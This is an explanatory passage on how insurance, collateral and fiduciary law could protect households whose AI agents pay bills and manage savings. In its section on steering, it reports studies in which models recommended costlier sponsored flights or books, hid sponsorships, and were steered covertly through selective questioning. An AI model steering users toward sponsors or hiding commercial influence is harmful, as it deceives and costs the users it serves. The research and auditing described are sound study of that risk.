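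A firm in this position also has little reason to buy insurance. If the party with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium pays for losses it would never have borne. Governments can make the insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers, and the firm then has to pay for the risk it creates. But in Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes proper care only if the insurer can observe its precautions and set its premium accordingly. Otherwise it takes no care, because its premium is the same whatever it does. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need the same access to tests and payment logs as the managers of a public fund.

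A government could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets before entering the business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this may keep out firms that should be allowed in. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that causes 100,000 dollars of harm on average but could cause several million. A rule that requires 2 million dollars in assets shuts out an owner who could easily pay for the average harm. A small provider whose agents only pay telephone bills might be in the same position. The law can also make a richer party liable, provided that party has some control over the one that causes the harm. For an AI agent, the richer party could be the developer of the underlying model.

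The agent is the extreme case of a judgment-proof party. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, according to which software can't own property or bear liability under American law. Even an agent with its own digital wallet is spending someone else's money, so any promise to compensate the household has to be backed by the assets of a person or company.

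### Ways to put money behind a promise

Suppose the household hires a builder to repair its roof for $1,900. The household doesn't want to pay before the work is done, and the builder doesn't want to start without knowing he will be paid.

The household and the builder can use escrow, in which a third party holds the 1,900 dollars and releases it when the roof is finished. The builder might also post collateral, for example 500 dollars that he forfeits if he abandons the job. Or he might buy a performance bond, in which a guarantor promises to pay the household up to a fixed sum or have the work finished if the builder doesn't do it. The guarantor can then try to recover its money from the builder, so it has a reason to vet him before issuing the bond.

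Insurance moves the loss to a company that has agreed to bear it. In underwriting, the insurer estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be, and decides on what terms to accept the risk. The premium it charges covers the expected loss plus a "loading" for administration, capital and profit.

The premium is *p* × (*L* − *D*) × (1 + λ), where *p* is the chance of failure, *L* the loss when the job fails, *D* the collateral and λ the loading. Suppose an agent handles a 10,000-dollar currency exchange, fails 2% of the time, and loses half the money when it fails. The expected loss is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 dollars. With a 30% loading and no collateral, the premium is 130 dollars.

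If the provider posts 2,000 dollars of collateral, the insurer pays only 3,000 dollars after a failure. Its expected payout falls to 60 dollars and the premium to 78. The provider now bears the other 40 dollars of expected loss and may add them to its fee, in which case the user saves less than the drop in the premium. But the collateral gives the provider a reason to improve its agent, because halving the failure rate would save it 20 dollars a job in forfeited collateral.

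### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines these tools into the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for jobs that people give to AI agents. Its seven authors work at Microsoft Research, Columbia, Google DeepMind, Stanford and two agent-payments companies, t54.ai and Virtuals. The paper gives only their personal views, but t54.ai publishes the standard's code and could gain from its adoption.

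The standard involves a user (or an assistant agent acting for her), a provider whose agent does the job, an insurer (called the underwriter), and sometimes an evaluator who decides whether the job succeeded. The standard sorts jobs by whether the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result. In a fee-only job, such as preparing a slide deck, the user risks little more than the fee, so holding the fee in escrow is enough. In a fund-involving job, such as a currency trade, the agent also handles the user's own money, which holding the fee in escrow does little to protect.

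In the paper's example, a user named Andy wants to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant requests the exchange and offers a fee of 50 cents. The provider asks for 2 dollars, and they agree on that.
2. Both sides sign an agreement that sets out the task, what counts as success, the deadlines and who holds the money. Every later step has to cite a digital fingerprint of this agreement, so neither side can quietly switch to different terms.
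3. The assistant puts the 2-dollar fee in escrow.
4. The insurer looks at the job and offers to cover the 10 dollars for a premium of 20 cents, if the provider posts 1 dollar of collateral.
5. If Andy pays and the provider posts the collateral, the cover takes effect. If either refuses, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement that he accepts the whole risk.
6. The assistant has to approve the release of the 10 dollars, together with either Andy or the insurer. The agent then makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
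7. The evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the job passes, the provider gets its fee and its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back, and he can claim his loss from the insurer up to the limit of the cover. The provider may forfeit its collateral.

A signed mandate like those Google designed can show that Andy authorised the exchange. The standard then governs what happens to the money if the exchange goes wrong.

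Most of the household's jobs are fund-involving, since its agent spends the household's money before anyone checks the bill. Negotiating separate cover for each 60-dollar telephone bill would be impractical, so the household would need one policy for the whole year. At the error rate of one payment in 1,000, which gave a public fund a cost of 7.20 dollars per household, a private insurer with a 30% loading would charge a premium of 9.36 dollars. That premium is too small to pay for investigating many disputed claims, so the insurer would probably sell the provider one policy for all its users and pay small claims with few questions.

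### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs. Half the jobs involved less than about $55, though a few were much larger. The average chance of failure was 15%, and a failed job lost all the money. Users estimated the risk from a noisy record of 100 past jobs and bought cover when the expected loss exceeded the premium. The more collateral the insurer demanded, the less willing providers were to post it. When a provider refused, half the users went ahead without cover.

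With no loading and an insurer that knew each job's true risk, users bought cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than without insurance. But the insurer ended up $1,412 in debt. With a 10% loading, it ended up $3,419 ahead. When the loading reached 100%, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. Failures also fell by 12% to 23%, because demands for collateral stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, though they would have stopped some good ones too.

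The 61% overstates how much better off users were, because the measure of loss excludes the premiums they paid. If an insurer adds no markup to expected claims, its customers as a group get back about what they pay in. They gain valuable certainty about their costs, but their average costs fall only where a provider forfeits collateral or a bad job is prevented.

The simulation also lets an insurer keep paying after it runs out of money. Users' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the insurer badly underestimated the risk and so sold cover too cheaply. In the most extreme case, users bought cover for 82% of jobs and the insurer finished $67,483 in debt. A real insurer would have stopped paying long before that, leaving users with unpaid claims in the same position as creditors of a bankrupt provider.

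Hua told Fortune that the standard makes user protection, its main promise, "deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). The payment rules are deterministic, but the insurer's ability to pay still depends on estimating the risks correctly. The paper acknowledges that pricing the risk is harder than settling the payments.

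### What the evaluator has to decide

The simulation assumes that everyone learns whether a job failed. In practice the evaluator has to decide, and the standard gives little guidance on who the evaluator should be or how to correct its mistakes. Each agreement has to set the criteria for judging the job. These can be simple for a currency exchange, because the bank's receipt shows the amount, the rate and the time. Lichtenberg's example of an agent that was supposed to exchange $10,000 but made a leveraged bet instead would be just as easy to judge.

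Other cases are harder to insure. Hinton (2026), in *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment*, reports an example from the product chief of Shufti, a company that sells identity checks for AI agents. An agent with permission to make payments of up to 5,000 dollars sends 4,000 dollars that its owner never meant to send. The payment passes every technical check, but the owner has still lost the money. If the agreement defines failure as going over the limit, the insurer owes nothing. If it defines failure as a payment the owner didn't intend, somebody has to find out what she intended, and she has a financial reason to say she didn't intend this one.

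The evaluator also needs to be independent, because it might favor a provider or insurer that chose and paid it. Hua and colleagues leave open which failures a program should settle, which need a human judge and which should go to court. A cheap rule that is sometimes wrong may be good enough for 140-dollar electricity bills, but a household disputing 1,900 dollars would want someone it could appeal to.

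### When many agents fail at once

An insurer makes money by pooling many risks that are mostly unrelated. Suppose it covers 10,000 of the currency jobs, with no collateral. It expects 200 failures at 5,000 dollars each, or 1 million dollars in claims. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of total claims (how far the total typically strays from its average) is 5,000 × √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 70,000 dollars. Premiums bring in 1.3 million dollars, so claims would have to be more than four standard deviations above average to exceed them, which is very unlikely.

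Now suppose all 10,000 jobs use the same agent, and a faulty update causes half of the jobs to fail. The insurer would owe 25 million dollars, more than 19 times what it collected.

Correlated failure can ruin an insurer even when the links between jobs are much weaker. The correlation ρ measures how strongly any two jobs' failures are related, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always fail together. For *n* jobs, the standard deviation of total claims is 700 × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ) dollars, where 700 dollars is the standard deviation for a single job. With 10,000 jobs, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 70,000 to about 700,000 dollars.

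Selling more policies no longer makes total claims much more predictable either. With a million independent jobs, the standard deviation of total claims is 0.7% of the expected amount, but if failures are correlated with ρ at 0.01, it stays at about 70% however many jobs the insurer adds.

The insurer could raise its premiums to cover the risk of the faulty update. If the update has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds 250,000 dollars to expected annual claims, or 25 dollars a job. But the insurer also needs about 25 million dollars on hand to pay the claims if it does happen. If investors want a 10% return for putting that money at risk, that adds 2.5 million dollars a year, or 250 dollars a job. The user would pay ten times as much for the insurer's capital as for the expected losses.

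Private insurers cover some disasters that hit many customers at once, such as hurricanes. They can estimate the risk from long records of storms, and they pass part of it to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers and spread the losses around the world. Spreading losses geographically helps less with a faulty AI model, because it can fail in many countries at the same time, and there is no long record of such failures. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit.

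Insurers can stay solvent by capping the total they will pay for one event or one provider, but users then get back only part of their money in the year when they most need it.

### How states stand behind other large risks

Governments have shared such losses when private insurers wouldn't bear them alone. American insurers began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act the next year. The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer pays its losses up to 20% of its annual premiums in the affected lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. The scheme covers up to $100 billion a year, and the government can recover some of its money through surcharges on policies.

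The nuclear scheme puts more of the cost on the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor has to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors have to contribute, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any costs above that.

AI providers could promise to cover each other's losses, as nuclear reactor operators do, which would give each provider a reason to watch the others' safety. But reactors in different states rarely fail together, while agents built on the same model might. If ten providers used the same model, the accident that required them all to contribute might already have bankrupted most of them. This arrangement would work much better if its members used different models.

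Public insurance can encourage risk if it is underpriced, as US federal flood insurance was. The programme, which began in 1968, charged many owners less than their risk justified, which subsidised living in places that flood. In 2017 Congress cancelled 16 billion dollars of the programme's debt to the Treasury, but the programme still owed more than 20 billion. A state guarantee for AI agents with premiums set too low would similarly subsidise the least careful providers. The danger may be greater than with floods, because providers decide how well to test their updates, whereas property owners have no control over rainfall.

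The terrorism scheme is probably the best model for covering a faulty update that affects millions of users, because private insurers pay first and so still have a reason to inspect what they cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, also treats catastrophic losses separately from ordinary ones. It argues that private insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on tasks such as collecting incident data and modelling catastrophes.

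### What insurers sold and excluded in 2025 and 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered some losses from AI because they did not explicitly exclude them. Lyons calls this "silent AI". The insurers AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American then asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI-related claims, according to a Financial Times report that Ross (2026) cites.

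In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only that last category, and the third excludes injury and damage from a firm's products and finished work. In July an executive who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, the office's parent company, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. By September they were on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

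These exclusions matter less to the household than headlines suggest because they apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and physical damage and wouldn't normally pay for a bill sent to the wrong account. Professional liability policies are the usual cover for a client's financial losses, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading to those too.

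Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies explicitly, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September, the insurer CFC followed its rival Beazley in adding explicit AI cover, but put it in an intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). That cover does not help with a mistaken payment. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

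Specialist firms have begun to fill gaps in insurance for AI. Armilla AI (2026) sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large or unusual risks. It announced in January that it would cover up to 25 million dollars per organisation, including claims that arise when an agent makes a wrong decision or misuses its tools. Testudo, another start-up with Lloyd's backing, offers up to 9.25 million dollars, according to *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), an online guide. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured firms' guarantees about the performance of their AI systems for some years, and its subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026.

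The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance to firms that pass tests and an audit under AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, Fortune (2025) reported. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that big insurers' balance sheets would back the policies. *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile, lists coverage limits of up to $50 million. It also says outside parties must check agents for false outputs at least every three months. If a provider updated its agent every two months, checks on that schedule would miss some versions.

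ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but its announcement doesn't give the insurer, the policy's limit or the number of tests the agents failed. In August the coding platform Lovable also gained the AIUC-1 certificate, with insurance from Lloyd's, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*.

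AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms they rated paid their fees. AIUC's founders answer that it would suffer if certified agents caused losses. That is a fair answer to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself, but a weaker one if other insurers cover them.

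Most information about this insurance comes from the firms that sell or buy it, and sellers also have an interest in publicising other insurers' exclusions. The exclusions are better documented because insurers have to file their wording with regulators. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze) describes the specialist policies as early-stage and not widely available.

Claims data would be the best evidence, but no insurer appears to have published how many claims it has received for AI agents' mistakes or how much it has paid. Ross reports that Testudo studies American lawsuits to see where liability arises, but lawsuits are a poor guide to the household's risk because hardly anyone sues over losing 450 dollars.

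### What cover could reach the household

All of these policies are for businesses, and a liability policy normally pays only when the insured business is legally liable. If the provider's terms validly disclaim responsibility for the agent's mistakes, its insurer may owe the household nothing, however high the policy's limit. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little for users unless lawmakers first made providers responsible for mistaken payments. A provider could also voluntarily promise refunds and insure that promise.

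The promise is much easier to insure on the terms a public fund would need, including the 500-dollar cap. Insurers could now cover losses such as duplicate payments and payments to the wrong account, because these mistakes are easy to recognise and the bank's records show how much left the account. Losses from an overpriced insurance policy or a leaked medical bill are much harder to cover because they are hard to measure.

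A 25-million-dollar limit would be enough to repay 50,000 households that each lost 500 dollars to the same attack, but only 1,250 if the attack emptied savings accounts of 20,000 dollars. Even with the cap in place, a provider with a million users could exhaust the limit, since the worst month would cost 500 million dollars. Covering losses on that scale would require contributions from the whole industry, and probably government backing.

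## Loyalty: fiduciary law and conflicts of interest

An insurer can cover a double payment because the bank's records show it. But if an agent renews the household's car insurance at 150 dollars instead of the 90 available elsewhere because the car insurer pays the agent's provider a commission, the records look normal. The agent followed its instructions, no fraudster took part, and the payment stayed under the cap. Fiduciary law deals with this kind of harm, in which someone who looks after another person's affairs uses the position for their own benefit.

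### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to carry out an entrusted task loyally and carefully in another person's interest. The duty of care requires the fiduciary to do the job as well as a prudent person in the same position would. The duty of loyalty forbids her to profit from the position, or to act when her interests conflict with the client's, unless the client knows the facts and agrees. A financial adviser who recommends a bad fund after sloppy research has breached the duty of care. If she recommends a decent fund because it pays her a secret commission, she has breached the duty of loyalty, even if the client makes money.

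Most civil claims are for compensation, so the claimant has to prove a loss. If a fiduciary is disloyal, a court can also cancel the transaction, cut her fees or order her to surrender her profit, even if the client lost nothing.

The House of Lords' 1966 decision in *Boardman v Phipps* shows how strict this last remedy can be. Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority stake in a badly run textile company. Using information he had gained while acting for the trust, he and a family member bought most of the other shares with their own money and turned the company around. They made about £75,000, and the trust made about £47,000 on the shares it already held. The judges accepted that both men had acted honestly, but ordered them, by three votes to two, to give up their profit, less a generous payment for their work. Under this rule, a client doesn't have to prove what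 an adviser would have done without the conflict, which the client can rarely know.

An ordinary depositor is only the bank's creditor, so the bank does not owe them this kind of loyalty, though many people assume it does. The House of Lords held in *Foley v Hill* in 1848 that money paid into a bank becomes the banker's own, and that the banker owes the customer an equal sum. The same rule applies in American law. A bank can therefore pay 0.1% on a checking account for years without mentioning that a rival pays 4%. Trustees and investment advisers do have fiduciary duties, as do the trust departments that some banks run to manage property for beneficiaries.

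Loyalty therefore explains little of people's trust in ordinary bank accounts. But an AI agent that decides where to keep the household's savings is doing an adviser's job, so the law on advisers is the better model for it.

The main US federal law on investment advisers is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which covers people paid to advise on securities such as shares and funds. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the Act reflects a fiduciary duty, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't have to prove that clients lost money to act against an adviser who hides a conflict of interest. Clients can't sue for damages under the Act, though they can ask a court to cancel their contract with the adviser.

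The Act already applies to automated advice. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over a service that used software to manage clients' portfolios. The service charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of each portfolio in cash at a Schwab bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. According to the SEC, Schwab's data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the charges.

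However, an ordinary savings account is generally not a security, so an AI agent that moves cash between savings accounts probably falls outside the Act. If the same agent put the cash in a money market fund, its provider might be covered.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent can commit the principal to contracts and owes the principal loyalty in return. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, says a computer program can't be an agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly.

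Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, likewise concludes that AI agents lack the legal capacity for the role, according to Better Markets, an American advocacy group. The group adds that this doesn't excuse the company behind the software. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's rules didn't allow. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it had said. The tribunal disagreed and made Air Canada pay.

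That case was fairly easy because Air Canada was plainly using the chatbot to deal with its customers. With a bill-paying agent, both the household and the provider use the software in some sense. The rule about instruments could work against the household, since a shop might argue that the agent was the household's instrument and that the household must pay for whatever the agent ordered.

A legislature could impose a duty of loyalty on the agent itself, but no court could enforce it. If a partner pays a commission, the provider receives it, so the agent has no profit to surrender. The agent also has no assets from which to pay compensation. Making agents legal persons wouldn't solve this unless someone also gave them money.

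The duty therefore has to fall on a company, and existing law probably doesn't put it there. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains that agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. A household may control what its AI agent does, but it doesn't control the company that built it. *Designing Loyalty* concludes that imposing the duty will take new legislation or regulation.

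### The case for putting the duty on providers

Genasci Smith and colleagues want that duty to cover both the developers who train the underlying model and the deployers who run the agent for users. They start with conflicts of interest that users can't see. Amazon's shopping agent, for example, can buy from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon also sells its own products and earns money from advertisers, and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs those interests against theirs. These interests give Amazon a motive to steer shoppers, but they don't show that it does.

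*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how a hidden conflict of interest could harm a user who got what she asked for. A platform could secretly instruct its shopping agent to prefer certain sellers. The agent finds the right item within her budget and she is satisfied, unaware that another seller had it for less. Agency law treats the lost saving as a harm because a loyal agent would have obtained it for her.

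According to the Stanford argument, disclosure doesn't solve the problem. A warning helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they don't like what they read. An agent's user may not see the options it rejected, and she may have told it to act without asking her.

An experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) supports this part of the argument. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or an AI assistant, and randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Of the people using a search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using an assistant told to persuade them to do so. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, and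 the drop from 61.2% was too small to rule out chance.

The stakes in this experiment were low. Participants were choosing a free book, which they could swap for a dollar, and the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so choosing one did little harm. But people who barely react to a label beside the product they are choosing are unlikely to react more to a sentence in an agent's terms of service.

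If disclosure isn't enough, the law has to regulate what companies do as well as what they reveal. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for developers and deployers:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
2. Don't let the agent steer users toward the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
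3. Use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

"Materially" is the weakest word here. A provider could argue that a slightly lower interest rate isn't material, and it might win. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) leaves a similar gap, since it objects to commercial interests when they lead to design choices that "primarily subordinate user welfare". The rule in *Boardman v Phipps* is much stricter, because it depends only on whether the fiduciary profited from the position without the client's consent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) comes closer, requiring a company with a conflict to disclose it, remove it or refuse to serve the user.

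The Stanford proposal is also narrow. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with a user's authority, and only within the task the user delegated. It is modelled on the American pension law of 1974, under which a firm is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe the household loyalty when its agent chose a savings account, but could still charge any price for the subscription. The duty would first apply in areas such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe fiduciary duties.

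### The objections of Khan and Pozen

Legal scholars had a similar argument about social media. Jack Balkin of Yale proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticized the proposal in 2019 in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*.

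Khan and Pozen argued that directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so they can't serve users' interests when these conflict with the company's. They also rejected the comparison with doctors. A doctor may face a conflict over a particular treatment, but she mostly earns her living by treating patients. Facebook earned nearly all its money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers. A duty of loyalty to users would either be strong enough to end that business or too weak to mean much. Khan and Pozen worried that it would also distract lawmakers from more effective measures, such as competition law.

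Balkin answered the point about shareholders by arguing that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so if a statute requires loyalty to users, shareholders can't complain that the company obeyed it. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders, and sometimes override them. These replies seem legally right, but managers whose pay depends on profits would still have reason to read the duty as narrowly as they could.

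The comparison with doctors works better for a bill-paying agent than it did for Facebook. The household gives the agent a defined task and authority over its money, much as it might instruct a lawyer. If the household pays a subscription, the provider can earn revenue without working against the household's interests. But if the provider depends on referral fees or advertising, Khan and Pozen's objection applies almost unchanged. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

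Enforcement is harder. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because users can't see this kind of steering and each usually loses little. They propose requiring companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. That should work reasonably well for an agent that deletes someone's email, but a company is unlikely to report that it has been taking commissions to steer its users.

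Regulators have sometimes found a way around this problem. Some American investment advisers had put clients into versions of funds that paid the adviser a fee, although a cheaper version of the same fund was available. In 2018 the SEC offered to waive penalties for advisers who reported themselves and warned of heavier ones for those who didn't. By March 2019, 79 firms had agreed to return more than $125 million. The SEC's threat was credible because fund documents listed the cheaper versions, so an examiner could check which version the adviser should have sold each client. An agent's choice among car insurance policies would be harder to check because policies differ in what they cover.

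### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a federal duty of loyalty for some AI agents. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, would forbid an agent to manage a user's accounts or purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It would also forbid foreseeable harm and conduct against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. A separate clause would require the care of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract or user consent could waive these duties.

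The loyalty clause has a drafting problem. The draft defines a custodial user agent as software, and software doesn't benefit from a commission. A court would probably understand that the clause refers to the provider, but it would be better to name the provider explicitly. The draft does require providers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents within the rules, and it holds them responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations.

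The draft covers agents acting on platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers. It includes personal finance services, so it could reach the largest banks, but not the small online banks that often pay the best rates. It leaves enforcement to the FTC, which would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The firm also expects the bill's duties to push providers away from advertising and toward subscriptions, which would remove some of the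 conflicts that Khan and Pozen thought a duty of loyalty couldn't deal with.

### Do models steer users?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as travel assistants on a booking site. Each model saw two flights, one of which cost nearly twice as much and came from an airline that paid the site a commission. The model's instructions suggested favoring the sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

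| Model | How often it recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer. They also tended not to disclose the sponsorship. In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, so a model that steers users toward sponsored options less often doesn't necessarily disclose the sponsorship more often.

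*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero, respectively. The models could evidently tell which flight was the better deal when asked to compare.

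A household could put a similar request in its agent's standing instructions, but this may work less reliably because developers often train models to prioritize a deployer's instructions over the user's. Also, if the agent buys without asking, nobody would read the table.

In both studies, a short instruction written by the deployer pushed models toward sponsors. Models might also favor their makers without any instruction, but the evidence is mixed. In the word-association tests of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models, in response to a social media post that tagged an AI company, how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035. When the post tagged the model's own maker, Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher, two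 GPT models' estimates didn't change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower. Neither test involved spending anyone's money.

For now, a household has more reason to worry about the provider's instructions than about a model's bias toward its maker. Most of the models in these tests have since been replaced, and newer ones may behave differently, but a model that follows instructions better could also serve a sponsor better. When Salvi and colleagues told their assistants to hide the promotion, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and people's ability to spot the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5% on the researchers' measure.

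### Designing an agent to be loyal

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns fiduciary duties into a procedure for designers. Designers first identify the context in which the system will operate and the people it will serve, and assess those people's interests. They then make the system loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires.

These steps take some judgement even for one household's savings. The context is a regulated market in which some accounts look alike but have different withdrawal rules. The agent may serve two adults who disagree about how much cash to keep at hand. Their interests include deposit insurance and quick access to the money as well as a high rate. The designer must settle these points before she can say what a loyal choice would be.

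Researchers have begun to train and test for loyalty directly. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies how to train models to protect their users when the other side knows more. It also tests a simpler alternative, a prompt that tells the model to consider what the user wants, which information from others may be biased, and what to keep private.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a user, and turns five duties from agency law into events that a program can check in the agent's log. An agent breaches loyalty if it commits the user to terms worse than her stated limit. This is a low standard, because an agent told to accept no less than 3.5% interest would pass at 3.8% even if it had ignored an offer of 4.3%. The benchmark does separately report how far the agent beats the user's limit.

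A deployer can also steer a model that recommends honestly. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant in which the component that recommends products has no information about sponsorship. The platform influences only which questions the assistant asks. If the sponsored product has a good battery, the assistant asks about battery life and not about weight. The user answers truthfully, and the recommender makes the best choice it can from the information it has. An auditor who tested only the final step would find nothing wrong. The paper shows with simulated shoppers that the method can work, but not that any company uses it.

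### The savings account at 3.8%

Suppose the household lets its agent choose where to keep the 20,000 dollars, which earn 0.1%, or 20 dollars a year. The agent moves them to an insured account that pays 3.8%, or 760 dollars. Another insured account with the same terms pays 4.3%, or 860 dollars. The agent chose the first because that bank is a partner of the agent's provider and pays the provider 60 dollars a year for each customer.

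The household loses 100 dollars a year and never notices, because its interest has risen by 740 dollars. If this happens to a million households, they lose 100 million dollars a year and the provider makes 60 million. Deposit insurance doesn't help because no bank has failed, and payment law doesn't help because the household authorised the transfer. Keeping the agent out of the savings account would have prevented the loss, but the household would have earned 20 dollars instead of 760.

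Training could make the model pick the 4.3% account whenever it is shown both. That wouldn't help if the provider left the better account off the agent's list, since even a perfectly loyal model can't choose an account it isn't shown. The provider also controls the training, and in this case it has a financial incentive of 60 million a year not to do it well.

The usual disclosure, a line in the terms saying that the provider "may receive compensation from partners", would probably change nothing. A message with the actual figures might work much better: "The agent has moved your savings to an account paying 3.8%. A similar account pays 4.3%. The difference costs you 100 dollars a year, and we receive 60." The success of the comparison table suggests that a plain comparison works better than a label, although that test measured what models recommended, not what people did. A provider that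 profits from the arrangement is unlikely to send such a message unless the law requires it.

An auditor could test whether a commission influences the agents' choices, which a household can't do. She could invent a thousand households, give their agents access to real interest rates and see how often the agents picked the partner's account when a better one existed. She could then remove the commission and run the test again. If the agents' choices changed, the commission was influencing them. She would need the provider's contracts with its partners, its instructions to the model and its list of accounts.

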